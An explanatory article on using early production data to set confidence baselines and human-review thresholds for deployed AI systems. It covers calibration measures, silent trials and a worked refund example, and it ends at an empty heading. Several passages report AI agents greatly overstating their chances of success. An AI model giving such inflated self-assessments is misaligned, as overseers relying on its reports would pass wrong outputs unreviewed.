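# Setting confidence baselines and human-review thresholds from the first weeks of a new AI deployment

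## Why a new deployment needs its own baseline

Many organisations now use AI systems to decide routine cases, such as whether a customer gets a refund, a scan needs a second look, or a post breaks the rules. For each case, the organisation has to choose whether a person checks the system's answer before it takes effect. In one common arrangement, the system gives each answer a confidence score, acts alone when the score is above a threshold, and passes the rest to a person. An organisation can set this threshold using data from the first weeks of live use, by comparing how confident the system was with how often it was right.

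For a single case, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the time a person would spend on it against the greater loss from acting on a wrong answer. Having people check every case is therefore safe but expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Even so, people remain closely involved in most such systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who work with AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 68% of the agents in production run at most ten steps before they need a person.

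A confidence score is a number that should be higher when a model's output is more likely to be right. It may be a probability that the model computes or a percentage that it writes under its answer. The threshold is the score below which a case goes to a person. Some systems reverse the scale. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for finding low-quality content in which the score measures suspicion, so people review the high-scoring cases and the low-scoring ones pass. A threshold also differs from a model's own "I don't know". *GLiDE* (2026) points out that a model learns to give that answer in training, whereas the user applies the threshold afterwards and can change it at will.

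Two rates describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without review. The selective error rate is the error rate among those cases alone. For *N* cases with scores *s* and a threshold τ, the definitions in *GLiDE* come to this:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of cases with } s\ge\tau}{N}$$

$$\text{selective error rate}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of wrong outputs with } s\ge\tau}{\text{number of cases with } s\ge\tau}$$

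*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats the selective error rate as a special case of selective risk, which can weight some errors more heavily than others. The selective error rate counts wrongly refusing a $5 refund and wrongly granting a $5,000 one as one error each.

Raising the threshold can only shrink coverage, and it lowers the error rate only if wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence scores than right ones. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports this pattern for its detector of AI-written peer reviews, which had an average confidence of 0.91 when correct and 0.72 when incorrect. With the threshold at 0.80, the detector classified 79% of the reviews by itself (its coverage) and was wrong on 5.3% of those (its selective error rate).

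An organisation can calculate coverage from the confidence scores alone, but it needs cases with known answers to calculate the selective error rate. Early production data are the live cases a system handles in its first weeks in a new setting, along with its outputs and whatever the organisation learns about whether they were correct. The baseline is the record of confidence scores, error rates and hand-offs to people drawn from these data. The organisation uses it to set the human-review threshold and can compare the system's later behaviour with it.

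### An invented example: refund requests

A retailer (invented, like all the numbers that follow) uses an AI assistant to decide 500 refund requests a day. The assistant gives each decision a confidence score. Staff take a random sample of 1,000 requests from the first weeks and work out the right decision for each, independently of the assistant. They find that the assistant made 80 errors.

| Confidence score | Checked cases | Errors | Error rate within the band | Coverage if the threshold is the band's lower edge | Selective error rate at that threshold |
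|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 40% | 1.0% (4 of 400) |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 60% | 1.7% (10 of 600) |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 80% | 3.25% (26 of 800) |
| Below 0.80 | 200 | 54 | 27.0% | 100% (no review) | 8.0% (80 of 1,000) |

The last two columns are cumulative. At a threshold of 0.90, the assistant handles every case in the top two rows without human review. That is 600 of the 1,000 checked cases, and it got 10 of them wrong.

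According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review percentage does not define an operating policy until someone states how many cases people will actually receive. At 500 requests a day, a threshold of 0.90 sends 200 requests to staff and lets about 5 wrong decisions through unreviewed. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 saves the retailer 100 reviews a day but lets through about 8 more wrong decisions, for a total of about 13. The cumulative error rate of 3.25% understates the risk of this change because it averages in the safer cases above 0.90, while the requests that lose their review are wrong 8% of the time.

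### Tolerance and threshold

To choose a row from the table, the retailer needs a tolerance, which is the error rate it will accept among unreviewed cases. People often confuse the tolerance with the threshold, partly because both get called "the threshold" in conversation. The tolerance is a policy choice that the retailer can make before the assistant handles any requests, based on what a wrong refund costs, what customers will put up with and what the law requires. The threshold has to be measured, which requires cases with scores and correct answers.

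With a tolerance of 2%, the lowest cut in the table that stays within it is 0.90. With a tolerance of 4% it is 0.80. The data are the same and only the policy has changed. Now hold the tolerance at 2% and suppose that the staff had found 12 errors between 0.90 and 0.95 instead of 6. The selective error rate at 0.90 would be 16 in 600, or 2.7%, and the threshold would have to rise to 0.95 although nobody's view of an acceptable error had moved. (All of this takes the observed rates at face value. How far 10 errors in 600 can be trusted is a question of sample size.)

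The technical literature divides the work in the same way. The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes a trained classifier, a sample of labelled cases and a desired risk, and returns a rule for which cases to accept. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* describes the reverse problem of fixing the coverage first and then getting the error rate as low as possible. A retailer whose staff can review only 100 requests a day faces the reverse problem. Its coverage has to be 80%, which in the example gives an error rate of 3.25%. If it also holds to a tolerance of 2%, it cannot meet both demands with this assistant, and it must hire reviewers, relax the tolerance or give the assistant fewer requests.

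*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is fit for a given job, stores the reliability target separately from the measured results. An organisation that changes its target can therefore recompute the threshold from its existing records. If the agent or the population of cases changes materially, the organisation has to run the agent again, because the old records come from a different agent or a different population.

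The order matters too, because an organisation that looks at the error rates before deciding what it can tolerate is likely to settle on roughly what the system delivers. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prisons and probation services, guards against this by defining quality gates in advance. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes a process in which reviewers sort errors by severity, the rate of each serious kind must fall below a set limit before the tool reaches more users, and a sustained spike in errors sends the tool back to the previous phase.

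### What tests before launch leave open

The retailer should set its threshold by checking the system on its own cases, even though a system normally arrives with test results. The best evidence for this comes from breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on live cases at two London screening services while its outputs had no influence on care. The system scores each case for suspicion of cancer and recommends recalling the woman for further examination if the score is above a threshold. The team had set the threshold for each service on historical data from around 2016. In live use, from late 2023, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about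 two weeks the team reset the thresholds on the new data, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The system's ability to tell cancers from normal scans had hardly changed. Its area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.98 in both the historical test and live use, when the team judged both by a comparable standard. The historical data had reliably shown how well the system could rank cases, but was a poor guide to where to set the threshold. Resetting the threshold only partly succeeded. The team had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, but at the second service the gap was still more than five.

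Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference to newer scanners, changed habits among the human readers and a different mix of cases. Each has an equivalent in office work. For example, the cases may involve a product line that did not exist when the vendor ran its tests, or requests in another language. The problem is worse for agents that can choose their own actions because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible system might take.

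A change in the mix of requests can raise the error rate even when no new kind of case appears. Suppose the two top bands in the refund table swap sizes, so that 200 requests score 0.95 or more and 400 fall between 0.90 and 0.95, while the assistant remains exactly as reliable within each band. It now makes 2 errors in the upper band and 12 in the lower, or 14 in 600. The selective error rate at 0.90 rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, which exceeds a tolerance of 2%.

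The surrounding workflow matters because people are part of the result. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the whole arrangement as

$$R(\tau)=c(\tau)\,a(\tau)+\bigl(1-c(\tau)\bigr)\,a_h$$

where *c* is coverage, *a* is the success rate on the cases the system handles alone and *a_h* is the rate at which reviewers get their cases right. A test of the model alone contains no information about the last term. It may be low: GitLab, a software company that publishes advice on working with AI agents, warns of reviewers who approve everything out of habit, and considers such a checkpoint worse than none.

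Overall accuracy, the figure vendors quote most often, is a weak guide to the threshold for another reason. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 clinical audit questions and asked how much human review each would need for 76% of all cases, including reviewed ones, to come out right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better. These figures assume that reviewers succeed 90% of the time, which nobody measured. They are also somewhat coarse, since a system that states only a few different confidence values allows only a few possible thresholds. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that two systems with the same test score can need quite different amounts of review.

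Sometimes accuracy itself falls after deployment. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 notes set aside for testing, it reached an F1 score of 0.92 for current side effects (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). On 884 live notes over three months, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The team attributes the drop to changes in how doctors write and in the mix of patients. Some of the drop may instead come from a difference in scoring, because the live scores also cover severity, cause and certainty, which the 0.92 does not.

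Published advice in radiology already reflects this experience. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European society for imaging informatics, advises hospitals to validate AI tools on their own patients and scanners, even when the tools carry the CE mark that European law requires. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* adds that hospitals should adjust the threshold locally where needed.

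### "Enough instances"

Outside medicine, the general advice is also to give a system more independence only as it proves reliable. GitLab describes a progression in which an agent first suggests, then acts with a person's approval, and finally runs by itself while people handle the exceptions. Before each step up, a team should set an explicit bar, "an accuracy or success rate over enough instances". GitLab calls this bar a threshold, but in the terms used above it is closer to a tolerance. Setting the bar first is sensible, because a team should make that policy choice before it sees the evidence. But GitLab leaves each team to decide how many instances are "enough". Inagaki likewise gives no figure for the "statistically meaningful" sample that people review in Recidiviz's final phase.

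A required pass rate means little without a minimum sample size. GitLab's *Rollout plan AI builder Beta release*, for a tool that writes configuration files, requires at least 95% of the files to be valid and runnable before the tool leaves its experimental phase, but doesn't specify how many files to test. A tool that actually fails 10% of the time would have about a 39% chance of passing a test on 20 files, but almost no chance on 2,000.

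## What a confidence baseline measures

A confidence baseline divides cases by score rather than combining them all into one pass rate. How useful this is depends partly on how the system produces the scores.

### Where the scores come from

A conventional classifier, such as a spam filter, computes a probability for each class, and the probability of the class it picks can serve as the confidence score. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to an input *x*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, multiply these into a probability for the whole answer:

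$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the input and the tokens before it. Longer answers get lower products because they have more factors, so developers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, as Lin, Lan and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), but the model divides its probability between them. A low score may therefore reflect phrasing rather than doubt about the fact.

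Most commercial interfaces do not expose token probabilities, as Matsnev notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), so many organisations cannot use them. They can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds little cost, but the number varies with the wording of the prompt. A low number may also mean either that the agent is unsure how to carry out a request or that it is unsure what the request is. Matsnev had agents give a separate number for each, so that unclear requests went back to the user. A retailer could do the same, sending ambiguous refund requests back to the customer and difficult ones to staff.

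Asking agents for more than a confidence score may lower their success rate. Across five models and five sets of tasks, agents averaged a 28.6% success rate when they gave one confidence score per step, and 27.0% when they also rated the clarity of the request and kept a record of both numbers. The difference is small, but it is a reason to settle the wording of the confidence prompt before the baseline period starts.

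A system can also answer the same case several times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence score. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compared two versions of this on a model that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. One version ran the model 30 times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and the other ran it on six flipped or rotated copies of each photograph. When one pixel the model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the wrong pixel showed more disagreement 72% of the time in the first version and 88% in the second. Maganti's explanation is that most errors lie along vessel edges and thin tips, where flipping or rotating the image changes the output. However, repetition only reveals errors that vary between runs. If the refund assistant's instructions contain an outdated returns policy, it may give the same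 wrong answer every time.

Finally, a second model can estimate whether the first one is right. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple checker for AI agents. It uses 48 statistics on the token probabilities across an agent's whole run, such as how they change from step to step, to estimate the probability that the run succeeded. Training such a checker requires past cases with known answers.

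Training a checker is not always better than using ordinary class probabilities. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to estimate a weak image classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong it is) on each image. The best network trained to predict the loss directly had an average error of 1.09, compared with 0.96 for a calculation from the weak classifier's own class probabilities and 0.28 for one from a much stronger classifier's. An organisation with access to the stronger classifier would probably use it for the task itself, so the fairer comparison is between 1.09 and 0.96, where class probabilities have only a small advantage.

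An organisation that switches from one kind of confidence score to another needs a new baseline. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

### One step or a whole task

An agent that works in several steps can have a score for each step and another for the whole task. Suppose that a task needs twenty steps, and that each succeeds with probability 0.99 independently of the others. The task then succeeds with probability

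$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$$

A reviewer who sees twenty steps scored 0.99 is looking at a task that fails nearly one time in five.

In practice the steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show why this matters. Suppose an agent's two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the scores and their product stay the same, but the task never succeeds. For twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the task's true success rate can be anywhere from 80%, if no two steps fail in the same task, to 99%, if the failures all fall in the same tasks. Multiplying the scores gives 82%, which is close to the worst case.

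There is some evidence that failures cluster. Lin and colleagues ran two models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They multiplied the step success rates together and compared the product with how often the agent had got that far without a failed step. Beyond the first few steps, the product was too low for both models. The product is also a poor estimate of task success for agents that can retry, because they can fail a step and still complete the task.

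*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes three simpler ways to get one score for a task: the confidence at the last step, the lowest confidence at any step, or the average. Matsnev tested these along with multiplication and found that multiplied scores can largely reflect the number of steps in the task. In ALFWorld, multiplied confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 to 0.96, but random numbers multiplied over the same number of steps reached 0.92 to 0.94. Longer runs failed more often and also had more factors to multiply. The effect was much weaker on a set of website tasks. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, with up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a prediction based only on the step number.

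For the refund assistant, the baseline should therefore record one confidence score for each finished decision and whether that decision was right, however many steps the assistant took. Scores for individual steps are still useful before an action that nobody can undo. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. The two mistakes may be equally likely, but checking beforehand is worth more for the email.

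### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score ranks well if wrong outputs tend to have lower scores than right ones. It is calibrated if the scores match how often outputs are right, so that about 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are right. A score can have either property without the other. The refund assistant was right on 920 of the 1,000 checked requests. If it had given every decision a score of 0.92, the score would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the errors from the rest. If it had instead given 0.52 to every right decision and 0.51 to every wrong one, the scores would be badly calibrated, but sending staff every decision scored below 0.52 would catch all 80 errors and include no right decisions.

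Researchers usually report three measures, which all need the same two inputs for each case *i*: the score *c<sub>i</sub>*, and a label *y<sub>i</sub>* that is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *N* cases into *M* bands by score and averages the gap between the share right and the mean score, with each band weighted by its number of cases *n<sub>m</sub>*:

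$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_m-\text{mean score}_m\bigr|$$

The refund table does not include the mean score in each band, so the calculation below assumes one.

| Confidence score | Checked cases | Mean score (assumed) | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 400 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
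| Below 0.80 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

$$\text{ECE}=0.4(0.01)+0.2(0.04)+0.2(0.06)+0.2(0.03)=0.03$$

The assistant is underconfident in the top three bands and overconfident in the lowest, but ECE doesn't show the direction of the gaps. It also doesn't measure ranking, so the useless constant score of 0.92 would have a perfect ECE of 0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better:

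$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better. If every request has its band's mean score, the assistant's Brier score is 0.065, compared with 0.074 for a constant score of 0.92. The assistant therefore does better than the constant on the Brier score, although it does worse on ECE.

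The third measure, AUROC, is the area under the ROC curve. For confidence scores, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j\mid y_i=1,\;y_j=0)$$

AUROC measures only ranking. It is 0.82 on the refund table, if a pair in the same band counts as half, and 0.5 for the constant score, the same as guessing.

ECE needs the most caution of the three with small samples. If a band has 10 checked requests that all score 0.9, a perfectly calibrated assistant gets exactly 9 of them right only 39% of the time. Otherwise the band shows a gap that is due to chance. The average gap is 0.07. Because the formula uses absolute values, these gaps add up across bands instead of cancelling, so a small sample makes a well-calibrated system look worse than it is. With 1,000 requests in the band, the average gap falls to about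 0.008. A perfectly calibrated assistant with the band sizes and mean scores in the table would still show an ECE of about 0.014 on average, so nearly half of the measured 0.03 could be noise.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bands. Merging the two lowest bands in the table lowers it from 0.03 to 0.018 without changing any score or outcome, because underconfidence in one band offsets overconfidence in the other. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice can change which of two methods looks better. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its bands and case counts.

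### What rescaling can repair

An organisation that finds its scores badly calibrated can rescale them. A common method, Platt scaling, turns each raw score *c* into a new score *ĉ*:

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The organisation chooses *a* and *b* to fit cases with known answers. If *a* is positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher new score, so the order of the cases stays the same. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any rescaling of this kind leaves AUROC and every available combination of coverage and error rate unchanged. This is because the cases with raw scores of at least τ are the same cases that have new scores of at least the rescaled value of τ. If rescaling turns 0.90 into 0.96 for the refund assistant, moving the threshold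 to 0.96 lets through the same 600 requests, with the same 10 errors.

Shen's experiments with eleven small language models show that calibration can improve greatly while ranking stays poor. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.030 but left the AUROC at 0.516. A larger model, Gemma3-12B, answered 89.2% of the same questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509, so high accuracy did not ensure good ranking. After rescaling, only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task had a threshold that Shen could certify for an error rate of 20%.

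The rescaling method also matters. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, fixes *b* at 0, so it cannot move a score across 0.5 or correct a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time. In Maganti's retina tests, it slightly worsened the ECE, from 0.035 to 0.043 for the version with random switching-off, and left the ranking unchanged. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the data, can give neighbouring scores the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold.

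Rescaling makes scores easier to interpret. A calibrated score of 0.9 means a 10% chance of error, which an organisation can weigh against the cost of a review. But rescaling requires cases with known answers, and an organisation that has those can use them to set its threshold directly on the raw scores.

### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did include such results, and showed that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made its calibration worse.

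Independent tests show large differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A quarter of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place or event, so the scores are a poor guide to how the models would do on office work.

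Even among the better models, an average can hide differences at the confidence levels that matter for a threshold. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on reasoning tasks about proofs. At the highest confidence level, where an organisation would let the system act alone, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5.

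The results for agents are much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each proposed solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
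| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

With 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are imprecise, and those for GPT and Claude are not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Platt scaling lowered GPT's ECE much more, to 0.01. But since the original estimates hardly distinguished good solutions from bad ones, the rescaled scores must be close to 35% for almost every task, so a threshold on them would be of little use.

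Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates while the agents were still working. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about the same amount in successful and failed runs, so a drop partway through a task was not a good reason to call in a person. Matsnev also found agents built on GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.24 and 0.66.

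These results may arise partly because stated confidence changes little with the difficulty of the task. In Shen's experiments, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level, not because they stated lower confidence when they were likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' agents, which used older models such as GPT-4.1, fit the same pattern. The ECE of their stated confidence was 0.121 on short factual questions, 0.454 on graduate-level science and 0.656 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On that exam, the trained checker lowered ECE to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64, so it mostly corrected the overall level of confidence and barely improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

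If this explanation is right, a calibration figure from a benchmark will not carry over to a deployment with easier or harder cases. A retailer that gets mostly simple requests may find its assistant underconfident, as in the invented table, even if the same model is badly overconfident about programming. There are also newer versions of the models in these studies, and their calibration could be better or worse.

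### Baselines without correct answers

The measures so far all need labels, but an organisation can also build a baseline from the system's logs alone. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises teams to collect an agent's metrics for two to four weeks. These include the number of reasoning rounds per task, how often the agent picks each tool, the rate of hand-offs to people, the share of tasks completed and the distribution of confidence scores. Teams then look for departures from the usual pattern, such as a slowly rising hand-off rate that never triggers a fixed-threshold alarm. AWS also recommends updating the baseline as normal behaviour changes.

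AWS does not explain the choice of two to four weeks, but that period gives plenty of data for this purpose. The refund assistant would handle 7,000 requests in two weeks, enough to estimate a 40% hand-off rate to within about one percentage point if the requests are independent. Two weeks also cover each day of the week twice. The retailer could use the estimate to plan how many staff it needs at a given threshold. It could also use the data to check whether the scores vary enough for a threshold to work. If 90% of requests had a score of exactly 0.95, any threshold would send staff either at least 90% of the requests or at most 10%.

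These data cannot show the error rate, however many requests they include. The hand-off rate at a threshold of 0.90 is 40% whether the other 300 requests a day contain 5 wrong decisions or 100. The completion rate doesn't measure errors either, because an assistant that wrongly refuses a refund has still completed the task. Even a steady confidence score can be far from the actual success rate. Before starting the programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on 22%.

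A label-free baseline is especially poor at catching errors that are present from the first day. Suppose the retailer extended its returns period from 14 to 30 days just before launch, but the assistant's instructions still contain the old rule. The assistant then confidently refuses every request made between day 15 and day 30. The scores, hand-offs and tool use are stable, so the monitoring raises no alarm. When someone corrects the instructions, the monitoring may flag the resulting change in behaviour as an anomaly.

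AWS tells teams to distinguish between changes in the inputs, changes in which output is correct for a given input, and declines in output quality. Logs can show changes in the inputs directly, but to detect the other two, someone has to know what the correct outputs were.

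## How to run the first period and obtain correct labels

To measure the assistant's error rate, the retailer needs to know the correct decision for a sample of live requests. How it can get these labels depends on who sees the assistant's answers in the first weeks and whether the answers take effect. The assistant can generate answers that staff don't see while they work as before (silent operation), propose answers that a person approves or changes (full human review), or act alone on a small part of the traffic (limited live use).

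### Silent operation

In silent operation, staff decide every refund request as usual, and the assistant receives a copy. Software stores the assistant's decision, its confidence score and the information it had at the time, all hidden from staff and customers. The retailer later compares the stored decisions with the correct ones. *Safe Rollout*, GitHub's guidance for automated workflows, advises teams to save each prediction when the system makes it instead of reconstructing it from logs afterwards.

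The retailer gets a score for all 500 requests a day, so it can calculate coverage at any threshold before the assistant affects any customers. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists choosing thresholds and testing whether a system fits the daily workflow among the uses of silent trials in hospitals. But during a silent trial, the retailer pays for the assistant and saves no staff time.

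Silent operation also seems to provide free labels, because staff decide every request anyway. But staff make mistakes, and a comparison with their decisions counts those mistakes against the assistant. Suppose that staff get 3% of requests wrong, that their errors are unrelated to the assistant's, and that the only possible answers are to grant or refuse. In the top confidence band, where the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, it would disagree with staff on 3.9% of requests:

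$$0.01\times 0.97+0.99\times 0.03\approx 0.039$$

The retailer would conclude that the assistant exceeds a 2% tolerance even in its best band. In the lowest band, the same staff errors would only raise the measured rate from 27% to 28%. Label errors therefore distort the measured rate most where the assistant is most reliable, which is where the retailer wants to stop reviewing. If staff and the assistant make the same mistake, such as relying on an outdated returns policy, the measured rate will be too low instead, because their matching wrong answers are counted as correct.

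Silent operation works less well for agents that take several steps. If the refund assistant tries to ask the customer for a photograph, the customer never sees the question and can't reply, so the rest of the run is guesswork. The agent can instead act on a copy of the real system. GitHub calls this "shadow evaluation", a term that other organisations use for ordinary silent operation. Using a copy tests whether the agent's actions work technically, but it still can't supply the customer's reply.

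Silent operation at a children's hospital in Toronto caught a failure that testing on held-back data had missed. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On images held back from its original data, the model had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.90. Between August and December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients without showing the doctors the results. The AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

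The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were right kidneys (42%, compared with 36%), and the new images were PNG files, whereas the original ones had been JPEGs. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Converting the new images to JPEG raised it to 0.84 without age and side, and to 0.85 with them. The file format therefore caused nearly all of the failure.

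Because the team had found this repair by experimenting on the trial's own images, the 0.85 did not come from an independent test. The team retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial, where the AUC was 0.91. The threshold did not recover as fully, so, as in the London breast-screening study, good ranking did not guarantee a well-placed threshold. The model had originally caught 92% of obstructed kidneys and cleared 69% of unobstructed ones. In the second trial it caught 97% but cleared only 54%, so many more unobstructed kidneys would have needed a closer look.

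Most published silent trials report less than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was clinically true at the site of use, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University, the review's corresponding author, adds in the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials concentrated on measures with no clinical use. There are no formal guidelines on how to run a silent trial.

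### Full review and limited live use

Under full human review, the assistant proposes a decision on every request, and a staff member approves or changes it before it reaches the customer. The retailer sees how often staff change the assistant's decisions, how long each review takes and how customers respond to the final decision. If the assistant needs a photograph, it can ask for one and continue once the customer replies. Few wrong decisions should reach customers if the reviewers catch them.

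Staff still handle all 500 requests a day, and reading a proposed answer may not be faster than working without one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked paid online workers to label quotes from community discussions by theme. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without help, and 66 to 79 seconds when they saw suggestions from GPT-4. Some of the extra time may have gone on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time. Reviewers may also approve the assistant's answer without working out the right one, which is a more serious problem for a baseline.

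In limited live use, the assistant's decisions on some requests take effect without review. If the retailer gives it a random 10% of requests and sets a provisional threshold of 0.90, the assistant handles about 30 requests a day alone and makes about one wrong decision every two days. The retailer can see real consequences, such as whether a refused customer complains or whether a refunded item comes back undamaged. Staff save a little time, but the errors harm customers.

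A random 10% of refund requests lets the retailer estimate the error rate for all of them. Starting with refunds under $20 would not, because the error rate on small, simple refunds does not carry over to the rest. Even with a random sample, waiting for errors to come to light would bias the results, because customers complain about refunds they were wrongly refused but rarely about refunds they should not have received.

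GitHub recommends a gradual progression like GitLab's, with shadow evaluation where needed before the workflow directly changes the live system. There is little evidence on how well such progressions work. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after its development and included 18. They found few studies of live systems, mostly in radiology and in wealthy countries.

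The refund assistant should probably run silently first, to expose faults like the image format problem before they do any harm, and then go live on a random share of requests. Full review makes sense when errors are too costly for limited live use or when the assistant has to interact with customers to finish a case. In all three designs, the labels should come from people who separately check a sample of requests without having seen the assistant's answer.

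### Blind checking

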